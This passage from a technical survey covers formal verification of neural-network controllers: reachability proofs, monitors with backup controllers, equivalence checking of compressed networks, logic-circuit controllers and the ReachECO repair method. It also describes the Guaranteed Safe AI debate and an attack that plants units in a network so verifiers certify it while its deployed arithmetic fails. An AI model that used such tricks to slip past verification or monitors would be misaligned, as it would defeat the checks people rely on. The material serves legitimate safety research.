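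Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compute a function that gives the smallest safety margin the system will reach from each state. In our example, with the best possible braking, that margin is the gap minus v²/2a. They also assume that the controller's measurements may be wrong by up to a fixed amount, and look for the most harmful errors. If the measured gap can be a metre too long, the controller has to keep an extra metre. The method can find the exact set of safe states for plants where other methods over-approximate, but on a grid the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

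### Carrying a proof over to a network

Engineers have proved many control strategies safe by hand, with the help of proof assistants. VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, reuses these proofs. It starts from a control envelope, which lists the actions allowed in each state without choosing among them. For cruise control, the envelope always allows full braking, and allows coasting or another acceleration when the gap to the car ahead is large enough.

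The first step is to prove in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with physical motion, that any controller that stays within an envelope of allowed actions is safe for unlimited time. Software then turns the envelope into a formula relating the current state to the chosen action, and a network verifier checks that the network satisfies this formula in every state covered by the invariant. If it does, the network takes only allowed actions, so the original proof applies to it.

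Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot handle the v² in the formula. The researchers' tool encloses the curve between straight pieces and gives each piece to an ordinary verifier. Because the enclosure is approximate, some of the violations it finds are not real. But a ReLU network is a single linear formula in a small region around any violation, so the tool can substitute that formula and check the exact curve. For a ReLU network and an invariant written with polynomials, this check is decidable, even though finding such an invariant may not be.

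Teuber and colleagues applied this to a cruise controller with four layers of 64 ReLUs. About 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which caused crashes in simulation. They trained it further, starting more of the practice runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds, the tool proved it safe except when the gap to the car ahead was almost zero. They suggest an emergency brake for that region. The proof covers a trip of any length, but it assumes that the car ahead never changes speed. In the competition benchmark the car ahead brakes, but the benchmark covers only five seconds.

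The method also found faults in networks that give vertical advice to aircraft. These have 270 ReLUs, and there is one network for each previous piece of advice. Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope that Mitsch, Platzer and others had already proved safe. When the other aircraft flies level, six of the eight networks they tested were unsafe. In one case the network advised the pilot to climb and then to descend, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. When the other aircraft climbs or descends, even the two safe networks can fail. Teuber and colleagues report that the analysis took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours per network.

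In another test, a network steering a simulated airship did very well on average, but the analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because unlikely gusts could make it fail. The researchers noticed this problem only when they tried to prove the controller safe.

### A racing car and a landing camera

Every result so far is about equations, and small changes to the equations can change whether a property holds. One competition benchmark requires a pendulum to swing to within a certain angle in half a second and stay there. Four tools proved this for a controller that updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The fifth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller updates continuously, and found a violation. *Closing the Loop* replaced the pendulum's smooth motion with short straight steps, and the property was again false.

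Ivanov and colleagues compared proofs with the behaviour of a real car, about a tenth of normal size, driving down a hallway and around a corner. A network steers the car using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The researchers wrote equations for the car and for the distance each beam should measure, trained networks in simulation, and tried to prove that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds.

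A full scan from the car's sensor has 1,081 beams, but the verification tool could handle only about 40. Near a corner, a small change in the car's position can change which wall a beam hits, and the tool has to follow each possibility separately. Analysing the network took only about a tenth of the time, and analysing the car and its sensor took the rest. The researchers trained twelve controllers that each used 21 beams, and proved ten of them safe.

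They then drove each controller ten times in a hallway with the modelled dimensions. Some surfaces there reflect laser beams away, so the sensor registers empty space where there is a wall. The researchers ran the tests once with most of these surfaces covered and once without:

| Runs without a crash | Reflective surfaces covered | Hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten controllers proved safe | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
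| Two controllers not proved safe | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that proofs correlate strongly with safe behaviour when the hallway resembles the model. The results with covered surfaces show that the model was fairly accurate, but not that the controllers proved safe were better, since the two unproved ones did at least as well. In the unchanged hallway, one of the controllers proved safe crashed in all ten runs. Its proof was correct for the equations, which did not include reflections. Removing five beams near the corner in simulation caused similar crashes, and the researchers could not train a controller that handled the missing beams.

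Cameras are harder to model than lasers because a picture depends on everything in view. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) covers a case with simple geometry, an aircraft landing with a camera. The runway is two straight lines, and a pixel is 1 if a line crosses it and 0 if not. Santa Cruz and Shoukry describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of the lines appear in the image, which removes most of the nonlinearity from the equations. The rest of the camera model can then be written as a ReLU network with weights set by hand, using about 17,000 ReLUs for each line. Joining this network to the controller gives a single network that maps the aircraft's position to its action, and an ordinary verifier can check it.

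The images are 16 by 16 pixels. The researchers divided the possible positions into 4,096 regions, and the verifier took an average of 76 seconds per region, so checking all of them would take about three and a half days. It found the controller safe in the regions they report. The study shows that a proof can cover a controller that uses a camera, but it does not yet extend to camera images of a real airport. The runway in the study has no markings, shadows or rain, the camera has no noise, and the aircraft flies at constant speed and always points at the runway.

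### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes this style of argument for AI systems in general. It calls for a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. These are close to the three inputs that Seshia, who also co-wrote this paper, listed with colleagues in 2016. The case for this approach is that a proof covers every situation in the model, while tests cover only the situations somebody tried, and a capable system may behave differently in others. A small program can check the proof even if an AI wrote it.

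Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, where the harms occur. Dickson argues that proofs will at best cover rough approximations of a system's behaviour for short periods. The threats that worry people most, such as an engineered disease, involve human bodies and societies, and nobody can model these in enough detail or fully measure their starting conditions. Dickson also doubts that AI will make such modelling possible in time to help.

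Defenders, including Nora Ammann in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), reply that the guarantee was always relative to a model, as a guarantee about a bridge is. They add that the model only has to include everything that could happen, not predict what will, and that engineers can start with narrow tasks where such a model is feasible.

Cruise control supports that reply. An engineer can assume only that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, rather than that it keeps a constant speed. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and the car behind can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 90 metres to stop, while the car ahead needs about 56. If we ignore reaction time, a gap of 34 metres is enough whatever the driver ahead does within that braking limit, so the engineer doesn't have to model the driver's decisions.

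The racing car shows where the reply fails. A model that covers everything the sensor might do must allow any beam to miss a wall. If every beam can miss at once, the car may not detect the walls, and no controller can be proved safe. The engineer therefore has to limit how many beams can fail, and the proof holds only if the real sensor stays within that limit. The problem is harder for an AI agent that writes to people. If the model allows readers to do anything, no message can be proved safe, and a narrower model requires a theory of how people respond. The defenders seem right about machines whose surroundings engineers can bound, but Dickson seems right about harms that depend on human choices.

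### Monitors and backup controllers

Intel's engineers turned the assumptions behind their proofs into checkers that ran during simulation. A car or aircraft can run similar checkers while it operates. The formula that VerSAILLE gives to a network verifier can also serve as a run-time monitor. The monitor checks whether the envelope allows each action before it takes effect. If the envelope doesn't allow it, a simple backup controller takes over. For cruise control, the backup is full braking.

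With this arrangement, engineers have to prove only the envelope, the monitor and the backup, which may be a few lines of code. The network needs no proof and can be any size. But a network that often proposes forbidden actions will make the car brake often, so proving the network in advance still helps keep the car comfortable and useful.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still work. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second with ten decisions a second, it must refuse to let the car coast once the gap is down to 11 metres. A monitor that waits until the gap is 8 metres is useless, for the same reason as the property at the start of this section. Some systems cannot simply stop. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup needs a safe manoeuvre it can continue for as long as necessary.

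A second kind of monitor checks the model, for example by comparing the car's measured deceleration with what the equations predict. An alarm on the road may come too late to help, whereas Intel's engineers got theirs in simulation and had time to correct an assumption before the chip was made. If the road is icy and the brakes can slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, a car closing at 10 metres per second needs 25 metres to brake. If it first brakes at 11 metres, the monitor can't detect the ice until there is too little room left.

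The backup can also fail for the same reason the network did. In the hallway, a monitor using the same laser scanner would also have read the wall as empty space and approved the turn into it. A second sensor that works differently, such as a bumper switch or sonar, would make that less likely, but engineers would then have to justify assuming that the two sensors don't fail together.

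## Equivalence checking, and controllers that are retrained, compressed or redeployed

A proof about a learned controller applies to one set of weights. Developers often change the weights afterwards by rounding them to fit a cheaper processor, deleting the least useful ones (pruning), or training further on new data. Chip makers have a similar problem each time a tool rewrites their design, and they use equivalence checking to avoid repeating every proof.

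### The miter

To compare two circuits, engineers connect each input of the first to the matching input of the second, so that both receive the same values. They feed each pair of matching outputs into an exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 only if its two inputs differ, and feed the outputs of these gates into an OR gate. The combined circuit, called a miter, outputs 1 exactly when the two circuits disagree. A SAT solver looks for inputs that make the miter output 1. If it finds some, the engineers have a test case that exposes the difference. If it proves that none exist, the circuits are equivalent.

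*Property Checking By Logic Relaxation* (2016) describes the miter for circuits with registers. Both circuits start in the same state, and the miter must output 0 at every clock tick. If the two circuits have matching registers, engineers can instead check whether, in a single tick, equal register values and equal inputs always lead to equal outputs and equal next register values.

### Matching points inside the circuits

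Suppose two circuits each add a pair of 64-bit numbers, starting from the lowest bit. At each position, an adder computes the next carry from two input bits, a and b, and the incoming carry, c. The two designers wrote this step differently:

(a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ (a ∨ b))

(a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ (a ⊕ b))

Here ⊕ means exclusive-or. The bracketed parts at the end differ only when a and b are both 1, and in that case the first part already makes the carry 1.

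The miter has 128 inputs, which allow 2^128 combinations. But a tool can first prove that the carries out of the lowest position match, and merge those two wires into one. The next carry then depends on only three signals, so the tool can check it with eight cases. It can check all 64 carries this way in at most 512 cases.

The tool finds matching wires automatically, usually by SAT sweeping, which *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes. It simulates both circuits on random inputs and lists the pairs of internal wires that always carried the same value. Working from the inputs towards the outputs, it uses a solver to try to prove each pair equal and merges the pairs that pass. This works well when the circuits share many equivalent internal points, as an original and its optimised version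 often do.

Multipliers are much harder to check. Chen and colleagues report that modern SAT solvers could not prove in 12 hours that the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers match. A method that in effect simulates every combination of inputs proved it in four minutes, but its memory use doubles with each extra input. Their tool chooses between the two methods for each pair of wires. In one industrial circuit, the SAT solver could not settle 10 of the 48 pairs within an hour, but the simulation settled each of them in under two and a half minutes. Another 16 pairs were too large for the simulation, and the SAT solver settled each in under a hundredth of a second.

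Exact equality also lets engineers chain these proofs from the RTL to the first netlist, and then to the netlist that physical design produces. After a small late edit, most wires still match their old counterparts, so the tool can merge them quickly and spend its time on the logic that depends on the edit. If the edit is supposed to change what the chip does, engineers make the same change in the RTL, prove the RTL's properties again, and check the edited gates against it.

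### What "the same" means for two networks

Rounding a network's weights changes nearly every output slightly, so exact equality is usually the wrong goal. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, use two weaker definitions. Two networks f₁ and f₂ are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs X if their outputs always differ by less than ε:

‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in X

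They are Top-1 equivalent if, for every x in X, both give the highest score to the same option.

Neither definition implies the other. If one network scores "left" at 0.51 and "right" at 0.49, and another swaps these scores, no score differs by more than 0.02, but the first network turns the aircraft left and the second turns it right. If the second network doubled all of the first one's scores, the choices would be identical but the scores would be far apart. In theory, proving either kind of equivalence is about as hard as proving an ordinary property of a ReLU network.

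Two controllers are Top-1 equivalent if they choose the same action in every state. They then produce the same runs, so every proof about one closed loop holds for the other. But pruning almost always changes some choices, so Teuber and colleagues consider Top-1 equivalence usually impossible to prove over large parts of the input space.

Equivalence within a tolerance is easier to achieve than exact equivalence, but it preserves a proof only if the proof established a margin at least as large as the tolerance. The two-ReLU network described earlier never outputs more than 2, and the property allows up to 2.5. A compressed version that stays within 0.4 of the original can't exceed 2.4, so it also satisfies the property. Unlike exact equivalence, tolerances add up over successive versions. Ten versions, each within 0.1 of the one before, could end up 1.0 away from the original. Developers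 therefore have to compare each new version with the one they verified, rather than with its predecessor.

### Following the difference through both networks

A simple way to bound the difference between two networks is to bound each one's outputs separately and subtract the ranges. Suppose the input x is between 0 and 10. The original network multiplies x by 0.53, applies a ReLU, and multiplies the result by 1.24. The rounded version uses 0.5 and 1.2. The original's output is between 0 and 6.572, and the rounded version's is between 0 and 6. These ranges alone show only that the original output minus the rounded one is between −6 and 6.572.

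This is far too loose because it allows the two networks to receive different inputs. Differential verification, which Paulsen and colleagues introduced in 2020 with a tool called ReluDiff, follows the difference itself from layer to layer. If h₁ and h₂ are the values entering a layer, and w₁ and w₂ are the two networks' weights, then:

w₁h₁ − w₂h₂ = w₁(h₁ − h₂) + (w₁ − w₂)h₂

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference this layer introduces. In the example, the first layer produces a difference of at most 0.03 × 10 = 0.3. A ReLU can shrink a difference but never enlarge it, so the second layer gives at most 1.24 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.572, which is the true maximum. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through the extreme case of two identical copies of a network, where this method gives a difference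 of exactly 0 but bounding each copy separately does not.

Teuber and colleagues built a newer tool, VeryDiff, which also records how the values in the two networks vary together. They compared it with general network verifiers on pairs consisting of a network and its pruned version. These are the numbers of ε-equivalence proofs:

| Networks | VeryDiff | α,β-CROWN | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 150 | 121 | 110 |
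| Handwritten digits | 352 | 175 | 10 |

On the ACAS Xu pairs that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster than α,β-CROWN. On the digit networks, it found fewer violations, 62 to α,β-CROWN's 110. The researchers warn that VeryDiff's advantage may shrink as the two networks' weights differ more.

Tracking the difference between the networks does not help prove Top-1 equivalence, and it slowed those proofs down. Suppose "left" leads "right" by any positive amount in the first network, and the lead can differ between the networks by up to 0.1. The second network's lead may then be as low as −0.1, so this bound does not prove that it also prefers "left". But if the first network's lead is at least 0.2, the second network must also prefer "left". VeryDiff can therefore check a weaker property, that the networks agree wherever the first one's confidence is at least a threshold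 δ. A threshold of 90% corresponds to a lead of about 2.2 in the raw scores. On networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 properties of this kind and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

For a controller, this leaves out the close decisions. They may be harmless, for example if both turns would avoid the other aircraft, but a proof that ignores them can't show that. Such a proof also relies on the original network having low confidence when it should.

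### Rounding errors in the closed loop

Small processors often use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an implied binary point. With eight bits after the point, cutting off the remaining bits causes an error of less than 1/256. These errors build up through a network, and tools such as QEBVerif can bound their total effect on the output. The controller's developers then need to know how large an error the rest of the system can tolerate.

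Harikishan (2024), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors*, adds a fixed error to the controller's output during reachability analysis. If the system stays safe, a second tool generates fixed-point code whose error is no larger than the one added. Of twelve benchmarks, seven were proved safe for a limited time with an error of 0.001, and eight with an error of 0.00001.

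Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend the idea to runs of any length and show that some control strategies tolerate no error. Their simplest example is a robot that chooses its speed once a second and must not hit a wall. If it can only move forwards, it is safe as long as its speed in metres per second is no more than its distance from the wall in metres. At the wall itself, the speed must be exactly 0, and any upward rounding error causes a crash. Aiming to stop before the wall doesn't help, because a robot that creeps forward when it should stand still eventually hits it, so the robot has to be able to reverse.

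The researchers proved that a simple controller for a robot that can reverse is safe with errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured distance and the chosen speed. A 32-bit version had an error of at most 0.0000054, far below that limit, so their software used numbers of at most 17 bits. This cut the computation from 68 clock cycles to 30.

Teuber and colleagues found the same weakness in the cruise control envelope from the VerSAILLE work described earlier. The original proof assumed the car could always brake at exactly its maximum rate, so any shortfall made the proof invalid. After revising the envelope, they proved the network safe with an error of up to 1.0 in the acceleration it commands. The new proof took about nine minutes, compared with two for exact arithmetic, and generating the fixed-point code took an hour and a half.

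A controller that chooses from a list is harder to protect, because even a small error can change its choice when two scores are nearly equal. The researchers proved that a cruise controller that chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating stays safe with errors of up to 0.01 in its scores. Such errors may still change its choice in some states, but only where the new choice is also safe.

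### Reusing an old proof

If a new version falls outside the tolerance, the developers need a new proof, but they may be able to reuse work from the old one. Verifiers that use branch and bound spend much of their time finding which cases to split. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool, IVAN, that saves the splits from the first proof, removes those that helped little, and applies the rest to the updated network. In the paper's worked example, the new proof takes three bound calculations with IVAN, compared with nine from scratch.

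IVAN recalculates every bound with the new weights, so a misleading old proof can waste time but can't produce a false result. When the researchers rounded image classifiers to 16-bit integers, IVAN was 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as starting again. With 8-bit integers, which change the weights more, it was 1.3 to 2 times as fast. With random changes of 2% to every weight, IVAN still saved time on all five networks, but with changes of 10% it was slower than starting again on four of them.

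The old case split is sometimes certain to work. Suppose only the last layer's weights change, and the old proof showed that the output stayed at least 0.5 inside the permitted range. If the vector entering that layer never has a Euclidean norm above 10, changing the output's weight vector by less than 0.05 in the same norm shifts the output by less than that 0.5 margin. Ugare and colleagues derive a general bound of this kind.

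Reusing facts from an old proof is harder than reusing its splits, because a contradiction that a solver derived from the old weights may not hold for the new ones. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses such facts, but only when the network stays the same and the property or the inputs change. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reuses parts of proofs for a modified network, but notes that many results cannot be reused when the modification essentially changes the network's behaviour.

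### The network that actually runs

A network exists in several versions even if its weights never change. Developers train it in one program, export it to an ONNX file for the verifier, and run it with other software. Chip makers would check each translation for equivalence. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX format has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence, so a checker has no precise reference to compare against.

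The arithmetic also differs, because many verifiers ignore the running program's rounding. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this could invalidate a verifier's results. They dimmed a photograph until the verifier only just certified that small changes to it would not alter the network's answer. They then searched those small changes and found some that did alter the running program's answer. Different implementations of the same network rounded differently, so they had to search separately for each one.

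More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not solve this, because the result also depends on the order of the additions. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, because 2^53 + 1 has no exact representation and rounds to 2^53. Reordering the sum as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors divide long sums among many units, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the processor handles at once.

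*No Soundness in the Real World* turned this into an attack. It added units with weights like those in the sum above to a network that reads handwritten digits, so that the network gave wrong answers whenever the sum came out differently. One version read 98% of digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another was right 98% of the time when a graphics processor handled ten images together, and 0.1% when it handled them one at a time. All the verifiers tested caught the second fault, but they all missed faults triggered by a precision other than their own, as well as a fault triggered by a rare order of addition. That order did not occur in any of the eight environments tested.

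Networks that nobody has tampered with seem much less vulnerable. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that had been proved correct only for exact arithmetic. On three ordinary image classifiers, false certificates appeared only for changes to the image of about two millionths or less. A search found none at the sizes of change that people normally test. Murray then added a million to every unit in one layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the next. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the large numbers magnified the rounding errors, and at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates were now false. The gap between exact and floating-point arithmetic is therefore a smaller risk for a team that trained its own controller than for one that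 downloaded its controller from a stranger.

Murray also built a certifier that allows for rounding errors and still takes only milliseconds per image. For general verifiers, *No Soundness in the Real World* recommends fixing the order of operations on the deployed machine and following the same order in the proof. Fixed-point arithmetic is another option, because adding integers gives the same total in any order, provided the total fits. Compressing a controller can therefore make its behaviour easier to predict.

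In the verification competition, whether a counterexample is valid can depend on rounding. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's conditions by a small amount. This could enlarge the set of permitted inputs, so a property could be both correctly proved and correctly refuted. Under the 2026 rule, as Ladner and colleagues explain, the input must meet the specification's input conditions exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts in full. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise other tools that reported a proof.

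The rule makes results reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it can't settle borderline cases independently of the software. The reference program rounds too, so in principle a tool could lose points for a proof that is correct in exact arithmetic. A car maker's concern is that an accepted proof may not hold for its car, which will probably run different software from the competition's.

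### When the design does not stay fixed

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further, can change every weight, so a unit that used to output 0.731 might now output 0.734. SAT sweeping works by merging internal points that are exactly equal, and after fine-tuning there may be none. Differential verification only needs them to be close, which works as long as corresponding units still compute similar things. If the developers retrain from scratch, the seventeenth unit of the new network may respond to something unrelated to what the old seventeenth unit did, and the difference between them is then no longer useful.

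Developers also retrain a controller because they want it to behave differently. When chip engineers change a design's behaviour, they have new RTL to compare the gates with. A retrained network has no separate description of its new behaviour, so developers have only the new weights and the old version, which the new one is supposed to differ from.

One reply is to check only what changed. Suppose a team retrains its cruise controller to brake earlier when the gap is below 30 metres. It could require the two versions' accelerations to stay within 0.1 of each other at gaps of 30 metres or more, and the new version never to command a higher acceleration than the old one at shorter gaps. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express both requirements. Retraining won't change the behaviour exactly at 30 metres, so the team would probably need a buffer zone around that distance. The new controller will also take the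 car into states that the old one never reached, so comparing the two on recorded drives is not enough. The team must also be able to describe the intended change in numbers, which is possible for a gap but not for "recognise people carrying umbrellas".

The simplest response is to freeze the weights before release and run the full set of checks on each new version. This restores the assumption hardware engineers rely on, but the controller can't learn from what happens on the road until the next release. Even with frozen weights, a language model agent that keeps notes for itself can behave differently over time, because the notes become part of what it later observes. A proof would have to cover everything the notes might contain.

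A controller that learns in use has no final version to check. Its developers could let a copy learn while the proved version drives, and switch to the copy only after an automatic proof succeeds. The cruise controller's proof takes nine minutes and its code generation an hour and a half, so it could be updated every night but not several times a second. Reusing old proofs would save perhaps half or three-quarters of the proof time, which would still be too slow for updates several times a second. A failed proof may mean that the update is dangerous or just that the verifier ran out of time, and either way the car has to keep the old version.

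If the controller must learn continuously, a run-time monitor with a backup controller is a better fit, because the envelope it enforces doesn't depend on the weights and so remains valid after any update. But the monitor guarantees only what the envelope requires. For example, a monitor that always permits full braking wouldn't stop a cruise controller that had learned to brake sharply for no reason on an open road.

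## Controllers trained as logic circuits

The methods described so far adapt hardware verification to ordinary neural networks. Developers can also adapt the controller to hardware verification by training one that is itself a logic circuit. Such a controller has finitely many possible inputs, it computes without rounding errors, and engineers can edit it much as they edit a chip.

### Networks with one-bit weights

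Researchers first tried treating networks as logic circuits with binarised networks, in which every weight is +1 or −1 and every unit outputs one of the same two values. A unit with five inputs compares each input with its weight, counts the matches, and outputs +1 if there are at least three. A few logic gates and a counter can do this, so the whole network can be translated into a formula that a SAT solver can check.

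*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) gave the first exact translation of this kind for a deep network. For up to 95% of the handwritten digit images they tested, the researchers could determine whether a small change would make a five-layer network misread the digit. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) turned a network and its property into a miter that chip design tools could check. The researchers asked whether any image could make a traffic sign network report a stop sign and a priority road sign at once, both with high confidence. With 1,000 units in each of three layers, the tools ran out of memory until the researchers let units with matching weights share counters. Even with 500 units per layer, one query was unfinished after 90 minutes.

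Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver that handles the counting directly and writes a proof for a separate program to check. It produced checked proofs for 99% of the benchmark queries that had no violation, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. The checking also exposed a bug in the solver.

Logic gate networks have no weights. Each unit is a gate with two inputs, and training chooses which of the 16 possible functions it computes. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a SAT solver to find the confidence above which changing only a person's gender or ethnicity cannot change such a network's prediction. The networks had three layers of at most 300 gates each and worked on small tables of personal data. The solver finished within eight hours for every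 model except those with more than 100 gates per layer on one credit dataset.

### Differentiable Weightless Controllers

All these networks sort inputs into classes. A robot's controller has to turn continuous measurements into continuous actions, many times a second. Kresse and Lampert (2026), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, describe a logic circuit that does this in four stages:

1. It compares each measurement with a list of thresholds and outputs a 1 for each threshold reached. With thresholds at 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres, a gap of 25 metres becomes 1100. The experiments used 63 thresholds per measurement.
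2. The bits pass through two layers of lookup tables, usually 1,024 in each. A table reads six bits from the layer before and stores an output bit for each of their 64 combinations.
3. Each action has its own group of tables in the last layer, and a counter adds up the 1s in that group.
4. A small memory converts the count into an action, such as a motor force.

Training sets what each table contains, which bits it reads, and how counts are converted to actions. Ordinary training adjusts each number in the direction that improves the result, but a stored bit can only switch between 0 and 1, so it has no such direction. The training procedure estimates a direction by comparing a table's outputs for different input combinations. This lets Kresse and Lampert use standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

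After training, the controller consists of the tables, wiring and counters, which compile into a circuit that computes exactly the same function. Engineers can load this circuit onto an FPGA, a chip that is also built from lookup tables and whose logic they can configure after manufacture.

Kresse and Lampert tested the controllers on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They compared them with ordinary networks and with low-precision networks that use two or three bits per weight. The scores are medians over ten trained controllers:

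| Task | Ordinary network | Low-precision network | Logic circuit | Circuit's delay | Circuit's energy per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 4,700 | 5,700 | 20 ns | 2.3 nJ |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 10,500 | 7,500 | 30 ns | 2.1 nJ |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 1,900 | 3,100 | 30 ns | 2.3 nJ |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,000 | 6,100 | 20 ns | 2.2 nJ |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 4,700 | 5,000 | 30 ns | 2.1 nJ |

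On the same small FPGA, the low-precision networks took 210 to 243,000 nanoseconds and used 65 to 80,000 nanojoules per action. All these figures are estimates from design software, and those for the circuits leave out the fourth stage. Few robots need a new action every 30 nanoseconds, but the circuits' low energy use matters for a small drone.

The circuit did clearly worse only on HalfCheetah, where the robot learned to run, but more slowly. A much larger circuit, with 16,384 tables per layer and 255 thresholds per measurement, scored over 10,300 on that task. The good results also depend on the training algorithm. With two other common algorithms, the circuits did better than ordinary networks on some tasks and worse on others. With one of these algorithms, the Walker2d score fell from 2,400 to 1,300. Training a circuit took up to about three times as long as training an ordinary network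 on most tasks, and up to 7.7 times as long on Humanoid.

### Repairing a controller like a chip

Chip engineers sometimes find a fault after they have placed the gates and routed the wires. Rerunning the synthesis tool could rearrange the whole circuit, and they would then have to repeat the physical design and its timing checks. Instead, they issue an engineering change order, which alters a few gates and leaves the rest unchanged.

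ReachECO, a method from Kresse and colleagues, repairs a controller that fails its safety proof in the same way that engineers change a chip's circuit to meet a revised requirement. The difference is that ReachECO derives the revised requirement from the failed proof, while in a chip project a designer writes it.

The thresholds divide the possible states into boxes called policy cells. All states in a cell produce the same bits and therefore the same action. The cruise controllers in the study have 81 thresholds for the gap and 81 for the relative speed, which makes 82 × 82 = 6,724 cells. A reachability tool can look up the action for each cell, so it only has to approximate the motion of the cars.

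ReachECO works like this:

1. It runs a reachability analysis from boxes that cover every starting state. Whenever a box crosses into several cells, it splits the box at their boundaries.
2. If a box might reach an unsafe state before the next decision, it tries other actions from that box.
3. If none of them works, it goes back to the box before and looks for an action there that keeps the system safe for one step longer. It goes back as far as necessary. When it can show that every action it may try from a box leads to disaster, it marks the box as lost, and later searches avoid it.
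4. Each successful search produces a constraint listing the actions that work. A solver then chooses one action for each cell so that all the constraints hold, and prefers actions close to the original ones.
5. It changes those cells and resumes the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change could affect.

The car from earlier is closing on the one ahead at 10 metres per second and can reduce that speed by 5 metres per second every second. In this example, its controller decides once a second, and we follow a single state instead of a box. At a gap of 18 metres, the controller coasts. A second later the gap is 8 metres, the controller coasts again, and the cars collide.

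ReachECO tries full braking at 8 metres, which passes the one-step check because it leaves a gap of half a metre after one second. But the car is still closing at 5 metres per second, and the forward analysis soon reaches a state where no action prevents a crash. ReachECO goes back to 8 metres, finds no action that keeps the car safe for two seconds, and marks that state as lost too. It then goes back to 18 metres. Full braking there leaves 10.5 metres after one second and 8 metres after two, when the car has stopped closing. The repair must therefore change the decision at 18 metres.

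Constraints can conflict. For example, two runs might pass through the same cell, but the car must steer left in one and right in the other. ReachECO then looks for an earlier change that lets at least one run avoid the conflict. If the conflict goes back to the starting states, it returns "unknown".

The finished repair is a small circuit that runs alongside the original and adds no delay. It detects the changed cells from threshold bits that the controller already computes, looks up a correction in a memory, and adds it to the controller's count. The correction is zero for all other cells, so the decisions there stay the same, bit for bit.

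### What the guarantees assume

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about ReachECO. The soundness theorem is that any controller ReachECO returns is safe for the number of steps checked, or forever if the reachable set stops growing. The theorem assumes that the computed boxes contain every motion the plant's equations allow.

The termination theorem guarantees that ReachECO finishes if there are finitely many cells, candidate actions and time steps, and if the solver finds a joint repair whenever one exists.

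The completeness theorem guarantees that ReachECO will return a safe controller if it tries every possible action and the same approximate calculation could prove some controller with the same cells safe. Kresse and colleagues call an exhaustive search "largely aspirational", and their experiments used short lists of actions. A weaker version of the theorem covers short lists, but only if a safe controller exists that uses the original actions and those on the list. An answer of "unknown" therefore doesn't mean that no safe controller exists.

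### Cruise control and docking

Before repair, the five cruise controllers each crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 simulated drives. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for unlimited time, and their average score rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The repair took about two seconds when the researchers supplied the braking invariant, and 19 seconds when they supplied only the definition of a crash and full braking as the sole alternative action.

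With 11 alternative actions and no invariant, the search was impractical for gaps of up to 100 metres. For gaps of up to 30 metres, it took 29 seconds, or 163 seconds if ReachECO did not record lost states.

The researchers also tried retraining the same circuits on the failures that the verifier found. This eventually produced safe controllers too, but it changed the action in 97% of states, compared with 8% for ReachECO. The task is simple because the car ahead never changes speed and the relative acceleration can reach 100 metres per second squared, about ten times what a real car's brakes can produce.

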